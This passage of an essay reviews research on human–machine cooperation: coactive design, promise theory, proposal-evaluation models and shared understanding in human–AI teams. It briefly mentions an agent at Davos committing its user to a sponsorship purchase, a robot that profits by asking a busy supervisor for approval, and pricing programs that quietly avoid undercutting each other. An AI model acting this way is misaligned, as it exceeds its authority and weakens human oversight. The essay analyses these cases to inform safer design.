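It began partly as a criticism of "levels of autonomy", a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that this scale leaves out what people and machines need from each other. Near the middle of the scale, for example, the computer chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. The person must therefore be watching the computer and be able to stop the action, but the functions listed for that level don't include a way to stop it.

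One approach is to list what each party depends on the other for at each step of a task. To approve an action, for instance, a person needs to know what the action is, why the computer chose it and how confident it is. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) develops this approach into a method called interdependence analysis. The designer divides a task into steps, lists the abilities each step requires, and colour-codes a table to show who could perform each step and who could help.

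| Colour | For the performer | For a possible helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Has to supply what is missing |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

An orange cell for a helper marks a hard dependency, such as when a robot can't lift a heavy box by itself. Yellow and green cells mark soft dependencies, where help is optional. People seem to spend much of their time on soft dependencies, though designers may be tempted to ignore them. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which twelve people worked in teams of different sizes to find coloured blocks and deliver them in order. Typically, about 60% of what they said to each other was about where blocks were or how the work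 was going, though the teams could have finished without much of it.

Each dependency the designer decides to support creates requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the situation. Klein and colleagues had already asked for predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues count suggestions and warnings, as well as commands, as ways of directing a partner. The analysis adds a way to work out what these requirements mean for a particular machine. For example, a robot may be able to steer round obstacles but not always tell whether it could drive over one. A person can help only if she can see the obstacle, so the robot has to send her a picture. Her answer has to change what the robot does, and she has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it drives on.

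Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a tap and drive a car. Signals took at least half a second to travel over the network. Johnson's team first automated grasping the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each movement, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

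The operator ran 50 such sequences during the five hose tasks, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed, but Johnson and colleagues report that the team recovered each time. The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

The victory isn't a controlled test of coactive design, since the 26 teams that qualified also differed in their programmers, operators and walking software. The history of the hose task is better evidence because the team, robot and goal stayed the same, and the automation became useful once a person could see what it was about to do and change it.

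Coactive design doesn't reject shared goals. In their earlier paper, Johnson and colleagues say that people in a joint activity give up some autonomy to serve the group's goals. But the table in their method has no column for what each participant wants. Somebody must have chosen the task, so the work has a common purpose, but the operator could be taking part for the prize money.

### Promises and proposals

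An interdependence analysis needs a designer who knows the whole task. When AI agents from different companies deal with one another, there may be no such designer. Mark Burgess's promise theory, which dates from 2004, is for situations like this. It grew out of software that ran machines in data centres without a central controller. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to people and AI systems together. The theory's basic rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

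An exchange requires one agent to promise to provide something and another to promise to accept it. If both keep their promises, the second agent receives only what both promises cover. If a translation agent offers French and German and an editor accepts German and Polish, she gets only German translations. Burgess calls such exchanges voluntary cooperation, because nobody has to offer or accept. He contrasts this with an imposition, which is like throwing someone a ball without arranging it first.

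Neither party needs to share the other's goal. The translation agent's owner may want a fee and the editor may want to go home, though, as with the pilot and the controller, they probably want some of the same things.

Burgess's basic rule would have helped at Davos, where the agent promised on its user's behalf to buy a sponsorship. Under the rule, the agent could have promised only to pass on the offer, and the user himself would have had to promise to buy the sponsorship. An engineer can build this rule into an agent without improving its understanding of what its user wants, but users then have to answer more questions.

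Burgess's Downstream Principle is more debatable. It holds that the receiving agent has the final say over the outcome, because a receiver can always reject or alter what it gets. Burgess infers that users are responsible for relying on a service, and that blaming a chatbot for a bad answer doesn't help. This is good advice for an engineer, who can plan for broken promises and keep a second supplier, but a poor guide for a patient whose hospital has chosen the software. Burgess does allow that an agent with no alternative has in effect promised away its independence, and he treats moral blame as a separate human judgement.

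He also applies the word "promise" to things as different as cells and door handles. A door handle doesn't cooperate with anyone in Hoc's sense, since it can't try to make anything easier. Promise theory is more useful as a discipline for designers than as an account of cooperation.

In many systems, a person checks a machine's suggestion before anything happens. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models this in three stages: one party proposes an action, another evaluates it in a particular context, and the result determines what is done. The person and the machine each have their own reward function, so the evaluator may judge the action by quite different criteria from the proposer's. The context, which includes how much authority each has and how much attention is available, determines whether a proposal counts as advice, as a request for permission,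 or as invalid.

Some invented numbers show how this can coordinate parties with different aims. A robot values a short cut over a bridge at 10 and the long way round at 6. Its supervisor has to approve the bridge, and if she refuses, the delay reduces the value of the long way to 4. If she approves with probability *p*, proposing the bridge is worth

10*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

to the robot. This is more than 6 only if *p* is greater than 1/3. A supervisor who usually refuses will therefore change the robot's proposals, even though its rewards stay the same and it has no information about why she dislikes bridges.

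The same calculation creates a danger, because if she approves more readily when she is busy, the robot does better by asking her then. The framework lets a designer block this, for example by making a proposal lead to a safe fallback whenever her attention is low. Shekhar and colleagues accept that ordinary planning models could represent the same behaviour, but their framework keeps the evaluation separate from the rest of the model so that a designer can see and change it.

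### Reading the same goal differently

Goals that everyone has accepted can still cause trouble. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) is about long projects in which people and AI agents work at different times and rely on shared files. It describes a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees the data, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the results.

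Suppose the researchers decide over lunch that the hypothesis is probably wrong, and that the next analysis should only find out why. Nobody updates the files, so the agent writes code for a full test of the hypothesis. Its work is useless, even though it has an accurate copy of the team's official goal. Lindley and colleagues argue that goals, plans and roles can stay on record while their significance changes, so collaborators have to keep re-establishing what the record means for their current work. They describe a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it.

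This is a problem for Molinaro and colleagues' proposal to keep an explicit record of a user's goals. Such a record may help, but people and agents also need ways to question it and mark parts as outdated. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which context files made AI agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. They also cite evidence that language models do less than people to check that they and their partners understand each other.

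Lindley and colleagues draw their evidence from two studies of teams and from their experience of working with agents. They say these cases illustrate the framework and that nobody has yet tested it prospectively. The framework supports both sides of the debate about shared goals. Lindley and colleagues allow that collaborators may disagree, provided they understand their differences well enough to coordinate, but they also think participants need to know how their actions fit together to serve collective goals.

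### Long tasks, bad ends and careless drivers

That last point raises a serious objection to designing for coordination alone. Two people editing a report can accommodate each other's every change and still end up with a report that makes no sense. Adjusting in real time resolves clashes as they arise, but it doesn't give the work a direction. The obstacle in the road illustrates the same problem.

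However, not every participant needs to know the overall plan. An editor-in-chief can hold the plan for the report, as the director does in Salomone-Sehr's factory, while the others look after their own chapters. So the objection shows that long tasks need a common purpose, or at least somebody who keeps track of where the work is going, but not that a machine has to share the goal.

Smooth coordination can also serve a bad end. A lane-keeping system that adapts well to its driver will help a bank robber escape. A machine that shared the robber's payoff would be at least as harmful, since it would look for better escape routes. But designing for coordination can overlook outsiders, because it concentrates on the parties whose activities interact. Two pricing programs might adjust to each other so well that neither ever undercuts the other, and their customers, who have no way to interfere,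 would pay more. Observability and directability wouldn't help those customers unless the designer extended them to someone outside the arrangement, such as a regulator.

Drivers may also fight the system or trust it too much. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* suggests that many of the psychological problems with automation in cars come from poor communication between human and machine. A driver who can't tell why the wheel is resisting may push harder, and one who has never felt the system steer wrongly may stop checking it. The distracted drivers who loosened their grip under fixed guidance may have been cooperating sensibly with a reliable system or leaving the work to it. Their quick lane changes don't show which, because what matters is how they respond when the guidance is wrong or suddenly stops.

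In *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (2023), Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues note that over-reliance on automation is known to cause accidents. Their system lets the driver intervene without switching the automation off. This gives her a reason to keep steering when she disagrees with the automation, but it can't make her pay attention if she has no disagreement.

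Wada is concerned that drivers who always have help may lose the ability to manage without it. He recommends that the system take over what a driver finds too hard and leave her what she can manage with reasonable effort. He cites research on reverse parking in which assistance reduced drivers' workload while their skill improved. But parking is slow, and a driver who gets it wrong can usually try again, so it is much less certain that this kind of assistance would prepare her for the guidance failing on a motorway.
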